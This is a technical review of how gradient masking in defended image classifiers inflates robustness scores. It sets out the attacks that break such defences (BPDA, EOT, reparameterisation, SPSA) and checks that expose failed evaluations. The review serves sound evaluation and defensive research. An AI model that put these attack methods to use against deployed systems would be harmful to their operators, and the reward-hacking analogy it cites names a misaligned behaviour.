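# Shattered, stochastic and exploding gradients as causes of apparent robustness in defended models

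## What a robustness score measures and how a gradient misleads it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original "dog" labels the altered copy "truck". Researchers have known of such inputs for more than a decade and have proposed many defences, but neural networks remain far less robust than human vision (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

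People who propose a defence normally test it by attacking it, and the strongest general attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. This gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, giving how fast the model's error grows as that pixel changes. A defence can leave the gradient missing, wrong, noisy or numerically useless. The attack then fails and the model looks robust, even though all the adversarial examples still exist. This has happened often. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most proposed defences soon turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and cited more than a dozen papers in support. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) again blames loose evaluation for slow progress, even on small perturbations.

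### The terms of a test

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know and what they are allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would.

An attacker may want any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, which is harder). What the attacker may change is usually a matter of distance. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its true label and $c(x)$ for the label the model assigns. An altered input $x'$ is then an adversarial example if

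$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') \ne y.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest shift in any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, most evaluators use the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each colour value can then move by at most eight of its 255 steps. Such a budget rests on the assumption that no change this small alters what the picture shows. Real attackers are not bound by this limit, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They defend it because it is precise, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under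 more realistic conditions too.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and the defence, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a substitute model. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the system works (Kerckhoffs' principle), and the same assumption applies here. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

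### Why the score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. But evaluators would like to know the share of inputs that no change within the budget could cause the model to misclassify. Computing that share exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), the problem is NP-hard for norm-bounded changes even when the network has a single layer.

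Random sampling can't replace an attack, because it is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. An attack therefore has to search for failures, and it can miss ones that exist.

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 350 of them. The robust accuracy is 60%. Anyone can verify the 350 failures by feeding the altered images to the model and checking the labels. For the other 600, the evaluator knows only that this attack, with these settings, found no adversarial examples. The model may be robust on those images, or the attack may be weak. True robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and a better attack can only lower the upper bound. A defender therefore has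 to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one success.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this into a formula. Let $L$ be the true adversarial risk, the average over the data of the highest loss anywhere within the budget, and let $\hat{L}(a)$ be the average loss at the points that a particular attack $a$ finds. The difference

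$$\text{obscurity}(a) = L - \hat{L}(a)$$

is never negative, because no attack can find a loss above the highest one. In ordinary machine learning the loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so a larger test set gives a better answer. Here the estimate errs on the flattering side however many images the evaluator adds. Only a better attack closes the gap, and the gap can be the whole score: Uesato and colleagues brought one ImageNet defence from 75% accuracy down to 0% by changing the attack.

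*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a white-box score as both an upper bound on worst-case robustness and a conservative lower bound on robustness against less informed attackers, who should in principle do no better than an attacker with full knowledge. The lower bound depends on the white-box attack being adaptive, that is, designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it. Otherwise, an attacker who follows the gradient without checking whether it is reliable can do worse than one who has no access to it.

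### Where the gradient comes from

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

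Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the result back inside the budget. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random starting points within the budget.

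Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for trusting this procedure. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, and there were no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better points than PGD does. The conjecture is well supported for the networks they studied, but it doesn't cover attacks that work without the gradient, and it gives no reason to trust PGD when a defence has made the gradient unreliable.

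To see how that happens, take a common design, in which a preprocessor $g$ cleans or transforms the image and a classifier $f$ labels the result. The attacker controls $x$, but $f$ receives $z = g(x)$. The chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; J_f(z)^{\top}\; \nabla_{f} L.$$

A Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of every output of a function with respect to every input. From right to left, the factors in the product are the effect of the class scores on the loss, the effect of the classifier's input on those scores, and the effect of the attacker's pixels on the classifier's input. One bad factor is enough to ruin the product.

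The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, through $\mathrm{sgn}$, so an entry of $10^{-20}$ moves its pixel exactly as far as an entry of 10. PGD in this form can therefore work with very small gradients. It goes wrong at entries that rounding has turned into exact zeros, where the pixel doesn't move, and at entries with the wrong sign, where the pixel moves the wrong way.

### Masked gradients and obfuscated gradients

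The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They applied it to defences that build a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar training image. Adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of such a classifier often still fool the original.

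Their general objection was that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not make it less sensitive. An attacker can query the model, train a substitute on its answers, and use adversarial examples computed on the substitute against the original. They tried this on a network trained partly on adversarial examples of size 0.15. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time when computed directly on the network, and 39% of the time when computed on the substitute. The direct attacker had more information about the network but succeeded less often, so the 10% figure must have understated the network's weakness.

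The term "gradient masking" has since broadened. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) uses it for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms, whether or not the defender intended this. The gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction.

Training can cause gradient masking even when nothing in the model's design reveals it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on adversarial examples from single-step attacks like FGSM. A network can reach a low loss in such training by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface so sharply around each image that a single gradient step fails to produce an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues found that the networks did the latter. They compared the perturbations from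 a single-step attack with those from an iterative one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.13 for a standard Inception v3 network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained version. The gradient had not vanished, since its average norm was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), but its direction was useless to the attacker. They liken the effect to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not want.

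Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" to separate built-in masking from this learned masking. It means gradient masking that follows necessarily from how a defence is built, even if the designer didn't intend it. The distinction matters to an evaluator because built-in masking comes from a specific place in the code, such as a rounding step, a random draw or a long loop, and an attacker who finds it can work around it, whereas learned masking is spread through the weights.

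Athalye and colleagues divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

A gradient is **shattered** when it does not exist or is incorrect because of non-differentiable operations, numerical instability or faulty code. For example, if $g$ rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, its output is flat between the jumps, so $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The product is then zero even if $f$ is an ordinary undefended network, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Small changes to the input can still reach the classifier, because a pixel close to a jump needs only a slight change to round to the next level. Numerical problems can also affect the other factors in the product. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, found that floating-point arithmetic made gradients zero in models that had become completely confident in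 their answers.

**Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence uses randomness at test time. If $g$ applies a random transformation, $J_g$ changes with every draw, and so does the point $z$ at which the attacker evaluates $J_f$. If the randomness is inside the network, $J_f$ changes too. Each gradient is correct for its own draw, but the defence will use a different draw when it classifies the finished image, so a step that helped against the first may not help against the second. The attacker needs the gradient of the average loss over draws, and one sample is a poor estimate of it.

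**Vanishing and exploding gradients** shrink towards zero or grow without bound as they pass back through many steps. They occur when $g$ is a loop, such as an optimisation that repeatedly adjusts the image. Unrolling the loop, which means treating it as one very deep network, turns $J_g$ into a product with one Jacobian per step. This product can be useless even if every Jacobian is correct. Scaling the gradient by 0.9 at each of 100 steps leaves about 0.00003 of it, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

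The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A defence can be both non-differentiable and random. Athalye and colleagues also use "shattering" for some cases where every operation is differentiable but following the gradient fails to maximise the loss overall, which is close to the learned masking they wanted to treat separately. The classification works best as a guide to which factor to inspect.

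The term "shattered gradients" also has an older, unrelated meaning. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) used it for a difficulty in training deep networks. They showed that in a plain feedforward network before training, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$, until the gradients resemble white noise. The problem is much less severe in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers. These gradients exist and are correct, and the problem does not involve an attacker. Balduzzi and colleagues also distinguish it from vanishing and exploding gradients.

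### The 2018 study of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues based their classification on a case study of nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which excluded two defences with provable guarantees and one paper that argued only for black-box security. One of the nine papers presented a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors had not intended as a defence.

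The attacker in the study knew the architecture, the weights and the whole defence. Where a defence used randomness, the attacker knew its distribution but not the values it would draw. Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's own threat model, which matters because almost any model breaks if the attacker may exceed the budget. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. On ImageNet, they attempted the harder task of forcing a randomly chosen wrong label. Carlini and colleagues later reported that only four of the nine papers had complete source code available at the time, and that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

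Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and each kind required a different method of attack. For shattered gradients, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the missing derivative with that of a smooth approximation. For stochastic gradients, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws. For exploding gradients, reparameterisation rewrites the search so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the defence's loop. These methods circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly. When each defence was tested without the adversarial training that some of the papers had added, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

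Nine papers from one conference are not enough to estimate a failure rate for defences in general. But they were not an easy sample, since all had passed peer review and their authors claimed robustness against an attacker with full access.

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which trains the network on examples that PGD generates afresh against its current weights, and a variant of the same idea. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either one. They judged that PGD-based training leaves the gradient usable, partly because their gradient attacks succeeded on some inputs and partly because Mądry and colleagues had already run the checks that expose a masked gradient. Not all adversarial training leaves the gradient usable, since the networks in which Tramèr and colleagues found learned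 masking had also been adversarially trained, with single-step attacks. Even with a usable gradient, the score is not a guarantee. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, caution that adversarial examples may remain within the budget even after PGD-based training. The PGD-trained network scored 47% on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$, and Uesato and colleagues reduced that score further with their own attack in 2018.

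## Signs that the attack failed

A robust accuracy score doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack is weak, but other results from the same evaluation often do. Some patterns in those results cannot occur if the attack has searched properly, so an evaluator who finds one knows that the attack failed without having to build a better one. Athalye and colleagues listed five such patterns in their 2018 study.

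### Five results that should not occur

An iterative attack should never do worse than a one-step attack such as FGSM, because it could take the same single step, keep the result, and use its remaining steps to look for a better adversarial example. If FGSM succeeds more often, the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local optimum.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack either, since an attacker with full access can ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. This sign appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the 2018 study. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros recording which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network.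 When Athalye and colleagues repaired the white-box attack, accuracy fell to 30%, so the black-box result had revealed only part of the overestimate.

With unlimited distortion, accuracy should be zero. The attacker can swap the picture of a dog for a picture of a truck, and a classifier that recognises trucks will then give the wrong label. A much smaller budget already forces most of this collapse. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, no value is further than 0.5 from mid-grey:

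$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad \text{for every } x_i \in [0,1].$$

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform grey square. Whatever label the model gives that square is correct for only one class, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, this attack alone limits accuracy to 10%. Randomness doesn't help the defender, because any mixture of labels is still right one time in ten on average. So if a plot of accuracy against $\epsilon$ still shows 30% at $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack has failed. A defence that rejects suspicious inputs might refuse the grey square, but it would still have to accept genuine images.

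Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points from within the perturbation budget. If a few of them fool the model, misclassified inputs fill a noticeable part of that space, and the gradient attack should have found one. Finding none is only weak evidence that the attack worked, because random sampling misses rare failures.

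Finally, a larger budget should help the attack. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with $\epsilon$, and a rise in measured accuracy suggests that the attack failed. A long flat stretch is also suspicious, unless accuracy has already reached zero.

Evaluators can hide these signs by accident. Athalye and colleagues advise running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. This gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but the combined result doesn't show how the attacks compare, so evaluators should also publish each attack's score.

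### Why passing the list proves little

Any one of the five signs is good evidence that an attack failed, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack was good. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that many authors used it as a conclusive test anyway, and gives a counterexample.

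The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds fresh random noise inside the network each time it classifies an image. In the default version the noise goes into the weights, so that each weight $v_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer, and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the noise. The network learns $\alpha_i$ together with the weights during adversarial training. All weights in a layer can share one value of $\alpha$, or each channel or weight can have its own.

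Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked both versions with ten steps of PGD, restarting five times. At $\epsilon = 4/255$ the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the version with one noise strength per layer kept 60.60%, so the defence seemed to add almost ten percentage points. When they repeated the attack with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The plain network has no randomness to average over, so its accuracy is still 50.94%, and the noise had made the model slightly less accurate under attack.

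They found the same reversal under PGD in all sixteen noisy networks they tried, including six built on a transformer and fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, perhaps partly because they averaged over only five draws. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, adding noise raised accuracy from 27.24% to 31.07%, but the averaged attack lowered it to 25.90%.

The claim that the defence shows none of the five signs comes from the 2019 paper that introduced it, and Popovic and colleagues cite that claim without repeating the checks. Their own figures do confirm that one of the signs is absent. PGD left the noisy ResNet-50 with 60.60% accuracy and FGSM left it with 71.24%, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be.

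The list could miss this defence because a gradient from a single draw still points roughly uphill. PGD can still make progress, though less than it could without the noise, and extra steps and a larger budget still help. The five signs are good at detecting attacks that have stopped working, but this kind of noise only weakens the attack. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, and acknowledge that even this may not cover every case.

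### What to log while the attack runs

An evaluator can learn more by monitoring the attack as it runs than from the final scores, starting with the gradient. Useful quantities to log at each step are the gradient's norm and the share of its entries that are exactly zero. PGD with signs still works when the norm is small, but it can't use entries that are exactly zero. If 90% of the entries are zero, each step changes only a tenth of the image. Attacks that step along the raw gradient also need a norm large enough to change the image. Computing the gradient twice at the same point takes one more backward pass and shows whether the defence is random. None of these checks proves that the gradient's direction is useful. For example, the networks with learned masking in the previous section had larger gradients than the undefended one.

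The loss should rise over the attack's steps and then level off. If it is still climbing at the last step, the attack needed more steps or larger ones. If it jumps up and down, the defence may be random or discontinuous. If it never moves, the gradient is probably zero.

Robust accuracy can stop falling as an attack gets more steps and restarts even when the gradient is useless, yet evaluators often take the plateau as proof that the gradient is sound. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adversarial training, reports such a test on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% after 1,000, while 20 restarts of the 40-step attack brought it to 51.82%. The paper concludes that the attack was reaching its potential and was "free from issues of gradient obfuscation". The results support only the narrower claim that more steps or restarts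 would not strengthen this attack. An attack with a gradient of zero would show the same plateau, because every step would have length zero.

The paper's better evidence comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. In the main comparison, accuracy was 49.79% under AutoAttack and 52.97% under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts. A gap of this size is ordinary when one attack is stronger than another, and it doesn't suggest serious gradient masking. But it shows that accuracy that has levelled off under PGD can still fall under a stronger attack.

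Loss curves, like other diagnostics, should be recorded at the same attack budget as the score they are meant to explain. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks had trained on adversarial examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$, their mean losses at the last step were close, at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at $\epsilon = 0.2$ were far apart, at 8.35% and 68.24%, and Durgule concluded that loss curves don't reliably separate strong models from weak ones. But at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the budget used for the loss curves, the accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%.

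Durgule's second finding in the same study is more reliable. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps averaged 0.758 at the first step for the network trained at 0.1, but only 0.198 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. A gradient that changes direction early in the attack is therefore not enough to diagnose masking.

### Six automatic indicators

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of inspection into six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair. Two of them run before the attack. One flags any input whose gradient has zero norm or raises an error. The other looks for an unstable loss. It draws $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001 of the input, a change far too small to matter to a well-behaved model, and computes

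$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the input and $L_i$ the loss at the $i$-th nearby point. A value of 10% or more raises the flag. The threshold wasn't delicate: the two models with noisy gradients scored above 0.4, and all the others below 0.04.

Three more checks examine the finished attack:

- **Discarded successes.** The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks), which returned the last point instead of the best one.
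- **Unfinished search.** The best loss so far still improved over the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total improvement during the attack.
- **Failed transfer.** The attack fools the substitute model on which the attacker computed it, but not the real defence. This happens when an attacker leaves out an awkward component, such as an image compressor, to get a usable gradient.

In the sixth check, the evaluator attacks a small sample of images with no limit on distortion.

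Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and then repaired whatever the checks had flagged.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | What the checks flagged | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Zero gradient; unlimited attack failed | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable loss; discarded successes; unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 9% |
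| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable loss; discarded successes; unfinished search | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | 77% | Unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Failed transfer | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Unfinished search; unlimited attack failed | 3% |

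Some of the repairs were simple. The ensemble had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and a hundred steps broke it. The attack on the detector based on local changes had used the raw gradient, which was tiny, so it was enough to use the gradient's sign and double the number of steps. None of the checks flagged a problem in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network (0% robust accuracy) and one of an adversarially trained network (48%).

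Defensive distillation shows why one check is not enough. It trains a network to be so confident that its gradients become zero. The instability score and the measure of unfinished search were then also exactly zero, as they would be for a smooth model and a converged attack. Only the gradient check and the unlimited attack revealed the problem.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because other researchers had already shown that the defences' evaluations were wrong, and they set the thresholds on the same models. It isn't known how often the checks would miss a new kind of failure. They also tested six further models from leading venues. The unlimited attack failed on at least some images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable, but they didn't follow up with an attack that lowered the scores.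 An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search well within 8/255 of it, so the six flags justify retesting the models but don't show that their scores are too high.

A newer tool, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), automates the search for masked gradients, but its evidence has a similar gap. The paper reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged were correctly identified. This figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool missed, and those are the ones that would mislead an evaluator.

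### Planting an adversarial example

All the checks so far wait for something to look wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took the opposite approach and gave the attack a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

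1. Draw random points well inside the budget around the image, and one or more points exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network as far as its second-to-last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points (including the image itself) and one for the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
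4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the image.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none has failed, and the model's robustness can't explain the failure. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 0.95.

The test is too easy if the new layer assigns such a large region to the second class that even random guessing will hit it. To check for this, the test also includes a random attack with about the same number of queries. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version of the test and ease it until the attack being evaluated succeeds almost every time. If the random attack then does about as well, passing the test is no evidence that the evaluated attack is strong.

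Making the test harder can separate strong attacks from weak ones. Three attacks on one defence left it with accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues raised the difficulty by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example, the two weaker attacks scored lower and lower, while the strongest stayed at 1.0.

Of thirteen published defences tested, eleven had original evaluations that failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven. The other two are more convincing cases, because their evaluations failed the test before anyone had broken the defences. A defence by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack in its original evaluation found the planted example only 4% of the time. The cause was a coding mistake that let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack. These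 statistics are running averages that should stay fixed after training. With them frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

The other case was a defence that detects and rejects adversarial examples. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, it must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one version. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

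Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had given it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the modified network always predicts the true label for the starting image.

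The design may also remove a fault in the last layer, because it replaces that layer. To limit this, Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original ones, since very large or very small outputs can make an attack fail. They present the test only as a necessary condition. Failing it is strong evidence against an evaluation, but a better attack may still exist even if the evaluation passes.

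### The signs in recent papers

*Busting the Paper Ballot*, the 2025 study of classifiers for voting data, shows how to use the signs well. Besides the zero gradients described earlier, the researchers noticed that APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, didn't do steadily more damage to one network as $\epsilon$ grew. They looked for a cause instead of assuming the models were robust. They found it in floating-point arithmetic and changed the attack's loss function to get around it.

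*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a malware detector that rounds its input features more coarsely when it is uncertain. It estimates uncertainty by running the network ten times with random units switched off. Rounding and randomness are both classic sources of obfuscated gradients, and Chaudhary and Doppalpudi used the right tools, BPDA and EOT, to attack the detector. This adaptive attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than plain 20-step PGD, which succeeded 35.2% of the time.

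An attack built around the defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so this result suggests that the adaptive attack was badly tuned or had too few queries (at most 50). Chaudhary and Doppalpudi instead took the similar success rates across attacks as evidence of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". They also pointed to two black-box attacks that succeeded only 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, but they had capped those attacks at 5,000 and 3,000 queries. The detector may still be more robust than the undefended baseline, but the evaluation doesn't establish that.

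When a weaker attack beats a stronger one, the stronger attack has not always failed. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy by 92.0%, while 100 steps of APGD, a stronger attack, cut it by only 89.4%. But both attacks were minimising the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy, and APGD did better by that standard, removing 89.0% of the detections against 29.0% for PGD. An evaluator who sees this sign should therefore check whether the attack's loss and the reported score measure the same thing.

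Kang and Baek also count the failure of attacks transferred from other models as evidence against masking. This evidence is weaker because perturbations can fail to transfer between very different networks for many reasons, and Kang and Baek ran no attack that queries the detector directly.

### From symptom to mechanism

The five signs show that an attack has failed but don't reliably show why. Measuring the gradient and the loss helps narrow down the cause, but different causes can give similar measurements. Pintor and colleagues classify k-winners-take-all as a case of stochastic gradients because its loss is so jagged, although the defence makes no random draws. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and the set it keeps changes abruptly as the input changes. Fixing the random seed distinguishes a random defence from a discontinuous one, because the random defence then gives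 the same gradient every time at a given point, while the discontinuous one still has a jagged loss.

| Symptom | Mechanism to suspect first | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, mostly zeros, or raises an error | Shattered gradients | Find the operation at which the zeros or errors begin |
| Two gradients at the same point differ | Stochastic gradients | Average over more draws and see whether accuracy falls |
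| The gradient norm shrinks or grows with each pass through a loop | Vanishing or exploding gradients | Log the norm after every pass |
| The loss jumps under tiny changes to the input | Stochastic gradients, or shattered gradients from a discontinuity | Fix the random seed and repeat |
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Stochastic gradients, or a search stuck at a local optimum | Average the gradient; change the step size and starting points |
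| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Any of the three | Inspect the gradient stage by stage |
| An unlimited attack leaves accuracy above zero | Shattered or vanishing gradients | Count exact zeros; try a different loss |
| Random sampling finds what the gradient missed | Shattered gradients | Start the attack from the points that sampling found |
| A larger budget does not help | Shattered gradients, often from rounding error | Repeat in higher precision and scale the step size with the budget |
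| The loss is still rising at the last step | Probably none: too few steps, or steps that are too small | Run the attack until the loss levels off |
| The attack passes through an adversarial example but does not return it | None: faulty attack code | Keep the best point found |
| The attack misses a planted adversarial example | Any of the three, or faulty attack code | Repair the attack and repeat the test before trusting the score |

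## Attacks that do not use the defence's gradient

An evaluator can attack a model without differentiating it, either by using only the model's outputs or by computing gradients on a different model. These attacks can still work when a defence makes backpropagated gradients unreliable, so they are a useful check on a suspicious PGD score. If one finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, the PGD score was too high. If none does, the strength of that evidence depends on the strength of the attacks, which are often weak.

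### Finite differences and SPSA

The most direct substitute for backpropagation is to measure the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$, then lowers it by $h$, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so a single gradient takes 6,144 queries and a 100-step attack takes more than 600,000. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), an attack built on this formula, saves queries by estimating only some of the coordinates at each step, as Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*.

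Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) moves every coordinate at once. It needs two queries per estimate whatever the size of the image, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The attacker draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\; v.$$

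If the loss is smooth and $\delta$ is small, the fraction is close to the slope of the loss along $v$, which is $\sum_j v_j\, \partial L/\partial x_j$. Multiplying by $v_i$, and using $v_i^2 = 1$, gives

$$\hat g_i \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} v_i v_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}.$$

Each product $v_i v_j$ is as likely to be $+1$ as $-1$, so the sum averages to zero and the estimate is right on average. But in any single draw, the sum adds error from all the other coordinates. Its variance is $\sum_{j\neq i} (\partial L/\partial x_j)^2$, which is nearly the squared length of the gradient.

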